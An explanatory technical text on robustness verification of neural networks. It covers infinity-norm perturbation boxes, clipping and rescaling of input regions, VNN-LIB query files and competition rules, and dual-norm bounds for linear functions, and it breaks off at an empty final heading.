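# Infinity-norm perturbation sets and the input regions used in robustness verification

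## What robustness verification asks about a region of inputs

Robustness verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network gives an acceptable answer for every input in a stated region. The region usually contains every input within a small distance ε of one known input, such as a photograph with a correct label. Distance is most often measured with the infinity norm (ℓ∞), under which the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The region is then a box, with one interval of allowed values per pixel. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tabulates 39 verification methods, of which 27 accept ℓ∞ regions and only five accept regions based on ordinary straight-line distance.

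Robustness gets this much attention partly because it can be stated exactly in mathematics. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove in general that a classifier recognises cats. Robustness is a much weaker requirement, since it only means that small changes to an image should not change the classifier's answer.

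### Scores, margins and counterexamples

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. For an image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the list has 784 entries, one brightness between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a 28 × 28 grid, and the output has ten scores. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The network alternates between taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, plus a constant, and passing each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most popular is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

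Verification mostly works with differences between class scores. Let t be the correct class and sₖ(x) the score of class k on input x. The score margin of t over a rival class k is sₜ(x) − sₖ(x). The classifier labels x correctly exactly when the margin of t over every rival is positive.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a margin drops below zero and the answer changes. Sensor noise can have the same effect. Local robustness is the absence of such inputs near a given one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at an input x₀ if every x within distance ε of x₀ has the same top-scoring class as x₀. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*,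 require every such x to receive the *correct* class. The two definitions are equivalent when the network classifies x₀ correctly, but a network that misclassifies x₀ can satisfy only the first.

With the correct class as the standard, the whole claim fits into one inequality:

the minimum of sₜ(x) − sₖ(x), over all rival classes k and all inputs x in the region, is greater than 0.

This form is the same for any shape of region. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies it to regions in which only a few pixels may change, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses guaranteed lower bounds on the same margins over an ℓ∞ ball.

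Robustness verification is one case of a more general problem. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write every verification problem as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. Neither set has to involve a reference input. In one well-known example, a network steers an aircraft away from intruders by choosing the action with the lowest score, and X is a set of ranges for physical quantities. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and the aircraft itself is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

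A claim about all inputs in X is false if even one of them violates it, so verification programs generally solve the negated problem of finding a counterexample, an x in X whose output is not acceptable. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Results are reported in the terms of logic solvers, which call a problem "satisfiable" when it has a solution and "unsatisfiable" when it has none. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's annual competition, in which each specification file defines what counts as a counterexample. For robustness over a box, the condition is that the first wrong class wins, or the second does, and so on through the list. A result of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the network is robust over the box, which can confuse newcomers because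 the word sounds like a failure.

A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network once on the proposed input. The competition's organisers do this themselves and disregard the output the tool reported. They generally do not know the true answer to an instance in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore caught only if a rival tool finds an input that refutes it. The organisers penalise errors heavily. A correct answer of either kind scores ten points, a timeout or "unknown" scores zero, and a wrong answer scores minus 150.

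Testing also looks for counterexamples, one input at a time. Finding one proves that the network is not robust over the region, but a passed test covers only the point it tried, and the region has far too many points to test them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit could only be made a little darker, left unchanged or made a little lighter, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

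A proof covers only its own region. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes local robustness from global robustness, which requires stability around every possible input. Methods for verifying global robustness cannot handle networks as large as local methods can. Researchers therefore verify the regions around a set of sample images and treat the result as an estimate, with no guarantee for the regions around other images.

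### Four ways to measure a change

Let δ = x − x₀ be the change to the original input x₀, with coordinates δ₁, …, δₙ. The perturbation set is the set of changes δ that the problem allows. The input region is the set of points x₀ + δ for every δ in the perturbation set, restricted to the valid range of pixel values. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use, and they give four different values for δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

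| Measure | Formula | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) | All changes of size at most 1, in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (infinity norm) | max(\|δ₁\|, …, \|δₙ\|) | 0.4 | Square with sides of length 2, parallel to the axes |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean norm) | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | 0.5 | Disc of radius 1 |
| ℓ1 | \|δ₁\| + … + \|δₙ\| | 0.7 | Diamond with its corners on the axes, at distance 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of non-zero δᵢ | 2 | Cross formed by the two axes |

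Mathematicians call the set of all points within a given distance of a centre a ball, whatever its shape, so the square is an "ℓ∞ ball". ℓ0 is not a true norm, because doubling a vector should double its norm but doesn't change its number of non-zero coordinates. ℓ0 limits how many coordinates change but not how far, so the arms of the cross extend forever unless the valid range of pixel values cuts them short.

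At equal radius, the diamond lies inside the disc, and the disc inside the square. In the plane the difference is modest, with areas of 2, about 3.14 and 4 at radius 1, but it grows with the number of coordinates. At a corner of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, every coordinate has moved by the full ε, so the corner's Euclidean distance from the centre is √n × ε, where n is the number of coordinates. For a 784-pixel digit, that distance is 28ε. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known.

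Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one black pixel turned white. This change has size 1 in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the 7 contains every possible image, including the all-black and all-white ones, and no sensible classifier should call all of those a 7. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows only a few large changes. ℓ∞ is therefore the wrong measure for robustness to a drip of ink. It suits perturbations in which every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, independently of the others.

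Meng and colleagues trace the popularity of ℓ∞ in verification partly to an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, whose strength setting ε is an ℓ∞ radius. Liu and colleagues give a more mathematical reason, which also applies to ℓ1. Both balls have flat sides, so a finite list of linear inequalities can describe them exactly, which is impossible for a disc.

### Reachable sets and what counts as a proof

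The reachable set f(X) = {f(x) : x in X} contains every output the network produces from inputs in the region X. The network is robust on X exactly when the correct class scores strictly higher than every other class in each of these outputs.

Finding this set exactly takes a lot of computation, usually too much for large networks. Many methods instead compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the over-approximation contains no bad output, neither does the reachable set, and this is a complete proof even though the exact reachable set remains unknown. If the over-approximation does contain a bad output, the computation can't show whether a real input produces that output or it is only in the extra area the method added.

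Albarghouthi also gives an example with two classes. If a method bounds the first score between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, the second class wins on every input in the region. If the lower bound on the second score is loosened from 0.3 to 0.15, the bounds allow a first score of 0.18 with a second score of 0.16, and the first class would win. The check is then inconclusive, because two separate intervals don't show which scores occur together. Some input might produce that pair, or the second score might fall that low only on inputs where the first is 0.1, in which case the second class still wins everywhere.

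Testing has the opposite weakness. The outputs from a batch of tests form a subset of the reachable set, so a bad output among them disproves the property, but finding none leaves the question open. Many tools therefore run a quick search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof by over-approximation.

A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports that it does. Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. They treat termination, meaning that the method finishes in a finite number of steps, as a separate requirement. A method that meets all three always gives the right answer eventually, but it may take a long time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every question would be sound.

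Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. Meng and colleagues define soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. A program that approved every network would be complete by this definition, so completeness alone does not make a verifier good. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies both terms to the computed output set. The set is sound if it includes the output of every input in X, and complete if every point in it is the output of some input in X. An over-approximation is sound but usually incomplete, while the exact reachable set is both sound and complete.

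Reporting conventions also differ. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete method may report "violated" only because its over-approximation of the network's outputs includes bad ones, so a reported violation does not always correspond to an actual counterexample.

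A program that implements a sound verification method may not itself be sound, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round. Meng and colleagues warn that rounding errors can make a verifier miss violations, and in 2022 they knew of only three papers that had accounted for rounding.

### A small network to work through

The following network has two inputs and one output, which makes it small enough to verify by hand:

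h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Explanations of verification often use a sum and a difference in the first layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use this pair to show how a crude method loses information, and the sample network of Meng and colleagues begins with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ − 1.

The original input is (0.6, 0.4) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1, so the input region is the square where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The property to prove is that y stays above 0.5 on the whole square. Here y can be thought of as a score margin that must exceed 0.5 instead of zero. At the centre, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 0.8, so a test there passes. A counterexample would be any point in the square where y is 0.5 or less.

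## From an image and a radius to a box of allowed inputs

The largest of several numbers is at most ε exactly when every one of them is at most ε. The single condition ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε therefore splits into n separate conditions:

x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε, for each coordinate i from 1 to n.

Each pixel has its own interval and can take any value in it, regardless of the other pixels' values. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on attacks, describes this as a budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels can change. Under the Euclidean norm, the whole image shares one budget, so if one pixel changes by the full ε, no other pixel can change.

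### Cutting the box to valid brightness values

Pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so each interval has to stay within that range. The interval for coordinate i therefore runs from max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε). With a radius of 8/255, the norm alone allows a pixel of brightness 250/255 to range from 242/255 to 258/255, but the upper limit of 1 reduces this to [242/255, 1]. At the same radius, a mid-grey pixel of 128/255 has its full interval, [120/255, 136/255], and a black pixel has only the upper half, [0, 8/255].

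The clipped region is still a box, because the valid images form a box with every side running from 0 to 1, and the intersection of two boxes with parallel sides is a box. A Euclidean ball that extends past these limits is no longer a ball after clipping. A verifier designed for balls must then either handle the clipped shape or cover the whole ball, including invalid images. Covering the whole ball is safe, since a proof for a region also holds for every part of it, but it requires proving more, and the proof may fail because of an invalid image.

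Clipping also moves the centre. The original pixel value is 250/255, but the clipped interval [242/255, 1] has its centre at 248.5/255 and a half-width of 6.5/255. A program that stores a box as a centre and a list of half-widths has to recompute both after clipping.

Attack programs, which search the region for counterexamples, have to respect the same limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) defines an operation that resets any pixel outside its interval to the nearer end. Each pixel can be reset separately only because the intervals are independent. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains how Carlini and Wagner instead keep brightness between 0 and 1 by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Because tanh is a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid brightness, and the search doesn't need to limit w.

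### What rescaling does to the radius

Many image classifiers first normalise the brightness x in each colour channel by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ, so the network receives (x − μ)/σ. The subtraction shifts an interval without changing its width, but the division changes the width. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, becomes about 0.125 in a channel with σ = 0.25 and about 0.157 in a channel with σ = 0.2. A box with equal sides in brightness therefore usually has unequal sides after normalisation.

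The valid range changes too. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2, and the interval [242/255, 1] becomes roughly [1.796, 2]. A program that rescaled first and then clipped at 1 would produce an empty interval, because the lower end is above 1.

A published radius is hard to interpret without its scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives ε in brightness levels from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8 there equals 8/255 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a radius of 0.1 to attack a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Their preprocessed data had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range. In *The 7th International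 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list a traffic-sign benchmark with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These must be brightness levels, because a radius of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow every image.

### Boxes with unequal sides

A small change to the formula covers unequal sides. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the condition

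‖D⁻¹δ‖∞ ≤ 1,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries d₁, …, dₙ. Multiplying by D⁻¹ divides each δᵢ by dᵢ, so the condition says that |δᵢ| ≤ dᵢ for every i. The numbers dᵢ are the half-widths of the box. Setting them all to ε gives the ordinary ℓ∞ ball, and setting dᵢ to ε/σ for the channel that contains coordinate i gives the rescaled image region, before clipping.

A half-width of zero doesn't fit this form, because D would have no inverse, but intervals with equal ends cause no difficulty in practice. One benchmark in the competition depends on them. Its regions range from a single changeable pixel to all 150,528 inputs of a large image classifier. The benchmark fixes in advance which pixels may change, so each region is still a box, unlike an ℓ0 region, where the changed pixels can be anywhere.

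Some boxes have no original input at all. The aircraft example in the previous section comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified an early prototype of it that consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and five possible pieces of advice. They checked ten properties, each with its own ranges of flight conditions. Two of them show how much the ranges vary:

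| Input | Unit | Property 5 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | feet | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder, seen from the aircraft's own heading | radians | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to π |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | radians | −π to −π + 0.005 | −π to π |
| Own speed | feet per second | 100 to 400 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second | 0 to 400 | 0 to 1,200 |

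Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues proved it for one network in a little over five hours. Their program ran out of time on Property 7, which rules out strong turns when the two aircraft are far apart vertically. The box for Property 7 covers every direction and a very wide range of distances and speeds.

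A single radius would make no sense for these inputs, because a change of 0.1 is about an inch of distance but almost six degrees of direction. The weighted form can describe the box for Property 5, with, for example, a centre at 325 feet and a half-width of 75 feet for distance. But that centre is only a midpoint, not a recorded encounter with a known correct answer, and the property is a claim about a whole class of situations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) classes local robustness as a geometric property, which takes no account of what the inputs mean, and the ACAS Xu properties as domain-specific ones, which the engineers of the collision-avoidance software wrote from their knowledge of the task.

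Even a natural set of flight conditions doesn't always form one box. Property 6 concerns a distant intruder anywhere except within 0.7 radians of straight ahead. This region is continuous in the sky, but its angles fall into two ranges, from 0.7 to π and from −π to −0.7, because π and −π both mean directly behind the aircraft. A verifier therefore has to prove the property on two boxes.

### Storable images and the points between them

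The box is continuous, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255. The images it can hold therefore form a grid, which *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) writes as {0, …, 255}ᵈ, where d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. With a radius of 8/255, an entry that needs no clipping can take 17 grid values: the original level, the eight below it and the eight above. The clipped pixel from the earlier example can take 14, from 242 to 255.

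A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so it has 3,072 entries. If none of them needs clipping, the box contains 17³⁰⁷² storable images, a number with 3,780 digits. Even at a radius of 1/255, which the competition uses for a benchmark of image classifiers called vision transformers, each entry has three possible values and the number of images has 1,466 digits.

A proof over the continuous box covers all of these images, since each is a point in the box, and it also covers every point between them. Values between two grid levels occur in practice, for example when software resizes a photograph or averages several frames and passes the result to the network without rounding, or when a camera records more than 8 bits. If the network only receives 8-bit files, the proof covers more inputs than necessary.

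The extra coverage has a cost, because a counterexample anywhere in the box defeats the proof, even if no file can store it. Consider a toy classifier with one pixel, and let v = 255x be its brightness level. Suppose the score margin of the correct class is

ReLU(v − 100.5) + ReLU(100.5 − v) − 0.25.

The first two terms add up to the distance between v and 100.5. At every whole number this distance is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.25 and the classifier is right on every 8-bit image. At v = 100.5 the margin is −0.25. For any box containing that point, a correct verifier would report that the network is not robust, although no 8-bit image triggers the error.

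A counterexample may no longer be valid after it is rounded to the nearest storable image. Rounding moves each entry by up to half a level, and over thousands of entries this may be enough to restore the right answer. The rounded image may also fall outside the region. At a radius of 8/255, the ends of every interval are grid values, so rounding stays inside. At a radius of 0.1, which is 25.5 levels, an entry that has moved by the full radius can round to a change of 26 levels, which is too large. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distance between integer images instead. For a verifier, this would turn the region from a solid box into a very large set of separate points. The usual compromise is to prove what one can about the solid box and check separately whether a counterexample is still valid after rounding.

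### The region as a text file

Verification tools receive the network and the question in separate files. The usual format for the question is VNN-LIB, and its first version is little more than a list of inequalities. For the small network at the end of the previous section, the list reads:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.5))
(assert (<= X0 0.7))
(assert (>= X1 0.3))
(assert (<= X1 0.5))
(assert (<= Y0 0.5))
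```

The comparison sign comes before the two things it compares, and numbering starts at zero, so X0 is x₁. The first four lines define the box, with two inequalities per input. The last line negates the claim that y stays above 0.5, because the file describes a counterexample. Writers have to do this negation by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues consider a weakness of the format.

The file does not contain the norm, the radius or the original input. Whoever generates it has already added and subtracted ε, clipped the results, and rescaled them if the network expects rescaled inputs. A mistake in any of these steps produces a valid file that describes the wrong region, and the tool cannot detect the mistake.

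The files are also long. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 inequalities for the box alone, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness query for a smaller image that takes a couple of thousand lines, although the property can be written mathematically in one. They describe higher-level languages that generate such files automatically. In one of them, Vehicle, the writer defines a valid image as one with every pixel between 0 and 1, and a bounded perturbation as one with every entry between −ε and ε. The writer then requires the right answer for every bounded perturbation that gives a valid image when added to the original. This specification follows the definition of the input region almost word for word, including the clipping.

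Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the theory behind a new version of the format. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools had come to accept mutually incompatible variants of it. It also had no way to state what kind of numbers the variables stood for. In version 2.0 a file first declares the network's inputs and outputs, each with a type and a shape. After a line with the version number, the example begins like this:

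```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.5))
```

The input X is now a table with one row and two columns, and X[0,0] is its first entry. The remaining inequalities are written the same way.

The declared type determines whether a query is about exact numbers or the rounded ones that computers use. If the type is float32, a 32-bit number format, the query is about inputs in that format and the outputs the network computes from them. The type "real" explicitly permits a tool to treat the network as a function on exact numbers, and whoever writes it accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. A version 1.0 query could be read either way, and nothing in the file showed which reading the author intended. Types could in principle also express the pixel grid. A network that accepts whole numbers and divides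 them by 255 itself could declare an integer input, and the query would then cover only storable images.

Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, a rule that assigns each query an exact mathematical meaning. A query is satisfiable if some input of the declared type makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Because ONNX, the standard file format for the networks themselves, has no formal semantics, they list the information VNN-LIB needs about a network format and define everything else relative to that list. Version 2.0 has spread quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file, and the tools could read most of them.

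### Why counterexamples get no tolerance at the edge of the box

Rounding also affects how the competition checks counterexamples. A tool may return a point slightly outside the box because of the way it stores numbers. In earlier years the organisers accepted small violations of the stated conditions, up to a fixed tolerance. Since 2026 they have required the point to satisfy every input inequality in the file exactly.

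The reason is that a tolerance changes the set of allowed inputs. Suppose a classifier's margin is positive for every brightness up to 1 and first reaches zero at 1.00005. The network is robust on the clipped interval [242/255, 1], and a tool can correctly prove this. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could return 1.00005 as a counterexample and also be judged correct, although the value lies outside the stated region and is lighter than white. For an ℓ∞ region, accepting inputs that miss their intervals by up to τ amounts to raising the radius from ε to ε + τ and moving the clipping limits to −τ and 1 + τ, so the two tools would have checked different boxes. Ladner and colleagues point out more generally that relaxing the conditions can turn a problem with no counterexample into one that has some. Under the competition's rules, an accepted counterexample makes the opposing proof count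 as a wrong answer, which carries a large penalty.

The organisers are more lenient about outputs. They run the network themselves in one fixed software environment. If the output conditions hold exactly there, the counterexample is correct. If they hold only within 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that reported a proof. They allow this tolerance because a real counterexample close to the boundary between two classes can produce slightly different scores in different software. Inputs don't have this problem, since they can be compared directly with the ends of their intervals.

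Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run is itself a rounded computation, so a few borderline points could still pass in one environment and fail in another. Fixing the software versions makes the verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software.

### How the infinity norm became the convention

The first work on adversarial examples, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, measured changes by Euclidean distance rather than the infinity norm, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* points out that Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network, whereas later work mostly fixes a size in advance and checks whether any change within it succeeds. Fixing the size gives a verifier a defined region of inputs to check, which searching for the smallest change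 does not.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the infinity norm based on the precision of digital sensors. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, the sensor can't record the difference, so a classifier should not respond to it. This condition applies to each entry separately, so the natural measure of a perturbation is its largest entry in absolute value. The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, and so reaches a corner of the box in one step (before clipping).

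The precision argument justifies only very small boxes. Below a radius of 1/255, a box around an 8-bit image contains just one storable image, the original. Goodfellow and colleagues stayed close to this limit in their best-known demonstration, where ε was one step of the 8-bit scale. For handwritten digits, however, they used 0.25, about 64 steps, on the different grounds that pixels in these images represent either "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) remarks that image precision sets the radius in theory, but that the value for digits is much larger in practice. It still accepts the infinity norm as the better choice for such nearly black-and-white images, though it uses the Euclidean norm for its own analysis. A radius of 8/255 on colour photographs is eight times what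 the precision argument supports, so it also needs a separate justification.

Nobody in this early literature showed that the infinity norm matches human vision. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objected that changing one corner pixel by ε is far less visible than changing the whole image by ε, although both have the same ℓ∞ size. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* turns this kind of objection into a test. If s entries each change by an amount a, the size of the change is a × s^(1/p) in the p-norm and a in the infinity norm. If the infinity norm matched perception, the smallest noticeable a would be the same for one altered entry as for thousands. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm was best. They used ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most existing work had picked one of the three.

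Habit also explains much of the box's popularity. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised training against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one. For a box, the return step is just the pixel-by-pixel reset described above. In 2018, *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* called ℓ∞ bounds the most popular substitute for "visually indistinguishable", but acknowledged that such distances measure visual similarity poorly. It still argued for using them because progress on a simple problem might carry over to more realistic ones.

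Verification researchers adopted the convention early, partly through the influence of the gradient sign attack that Meng and colleagues describe and partly for a technical reason. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable, and these bounds are all that is needed to define a box. In addition to the ten flight properties, Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, defined with the infinity norm, at five input points of one ACAS Xu network with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At the first point, Reluplex found counterexamples at radii of 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025 and below. At the fifth point, it proved robustness at every radius tested, but the time rose from 6 seconds at the smallest to about four hours at the largest.

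## How the norm sets the bounds of a linear function

The simplest function to bound over a region is a linear one, a weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with fixed weights. Every neuron in the first layer computes such a sum, plus a constant, before its ReLU. Many verifiers also end by bounding one, even though the network itself is not linear. As Banerjee and Singh (2024) explain in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, these verifiers compute weights L and a constant b such that L·x + b never exceeds the score margin in the region. They then only have to check that L·x + b stays above zero throughout the region.

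Suppose the region is a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the p-norm, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives ℓ1 at p = 1, ℓ2 at p = 2 and ℓ∞ in the limit of large p. Over this ball, w·x takes exactly the values from

w·x₀ − ε‖w‖q to w·x₀ + ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With 1/∞ counted as zero, p = ∞ pairs with q = 1, p = 1 with q = ∞, and p = 2 with q = 2. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. For a box, where ε limits the largest change to any input coordinate, the bounds therefore depend on the sum of the absolute weights.

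### Proof for the box

Writing x as x₀ + δ gives w·x = w·x₀ + w·δ. The first term is fixed, so only w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ can vary.

In an ℓ∞ ball, each δᵢ can be any number from −ε to ε regardless of the other coordinates, so each term wᵢδᵢ can be maximised separately. Its maximum is ε|wᵢ|, reached at δᵢ = ε if wᵢ ≥ 0 and at δᵢ = −ε if wᵢ < 0. The maximum of the whole sum is therefore ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

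w·x reaches its maximum at x₀ + ε·sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight by 1, −1 or 0, and its minimum at x₀ − ε·sign(w). These points are opposite corners of the box if no weight is zero. If a weight is zero, its coordinate doesn't affect w·x, so other points may tie. On the straight line between the two points, w·x passes through every value in between, so the interval is exactly the set of values this one function takes on the box.

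The signs of the weights identify the corner where a linear function reaches its bound, so we don't need to search all 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional box. The fast gradient sign method from the previous section chooses a corner in the same way, using the gradient of the loss in place of w. For a linear margin, the two corners are the same, and the method finds the worst input in a single step.

### The Euclidean and ℓ1 cases

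*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. The formula for the bounds of a linear function follows almost immediately from this definition for any norm, and the main task is then to compute the dual norm.

For ℓ2, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Its maximum is ε‖w‖₂, reached when δ points along w and has length ε. For ℓ1, each term wᵢδᵢ is at most |δᵢ| × ‖w‖∞, so the sum is at most ε‖w‖∞. Putting the whole change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight reaches this limit. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q‖δ‖p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, covers all values of p ≥ 1.

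The weights w = (3, −4) and a radius of 0.1 show how different the best changes are:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Change that raises w·x most | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives one expression for every p above 1, in which the best δᵢ is proportional to sign(wᵢ) × |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so δ is proportional to w. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and, in the limit, only the signs of the weights matter. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial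 Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes the same pattern in attacks on classifiers, where ℓ∞ perturbations are small and affect every feature, whereas ℓ1 perturbations are sparse and may change only one.

The duality is older than its use in neural network verification. Xu and colleagues studied support vector machines, which are linear classifiers usually trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. They showed that if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, training with the penalty c‖w‖ is equivalent to training without a penalty under a worst-case disturbance of the training points. The sizes of the points' movements, measured in the dual norm, can add up to at most c. The key step in their proof is that w·δ has a maximum of c‖w‖ over a dual-norm ball of radius c. For instance, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights corresponds to disturbances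 measured by ℓ∞. Xu and colleagues credit Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis with finding the linear case independently, and they cite related results from 1997 for other problems.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formula. At the end of linear bound propagation, it turns a linear bound with weights A into a number by subtracting ε‖A‖q from the bound's value at x₀. The pairing of norms also applies to nonlinear functions. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) requires the q-norm for gradients whenever input changes are measured in the p-norm.

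### Bounds for the first layer of the example

The small network from the first section computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in its first layer, before the ReLUs. At the original input (0.6, 0.4) these sums are 1.0 and 0.2. Their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both vectors have an ℓ1 norm of 2, an ℓ2 norm of √2 ≈ 1.414 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. At radius 0.1 the bounds are:

| Region | Movement | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
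|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (square) | ±0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| ℓ2 (disc) | ±0.141 | 0.859 to 1.141 | 0.059 to 0.341 |
| ℓ1 (diamond) | ±0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

For the same radius, the function's value can move twice as far under ℓ∞ as under ℓ1. More than one point in the ℓ1 diamond reaches the maximum, because the weights are equally large. The sum x₁ + x₂ rises to 1.1 whether x₁ increases by 0.1, x₂ increases by 0.1, or both increase by 0.05.

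Each interval is exact, but the two sums reach their limits at different inputs. In the square, x₁ + x₂ is largest at the corner (0.7, 0.5) and x₁ − x₂ at the corner (0.7, 0.3). No input in the square reaches both maxima, 1.2 and 0.4, because that would require x₁ = 0.8.

### What clipping does to the formula

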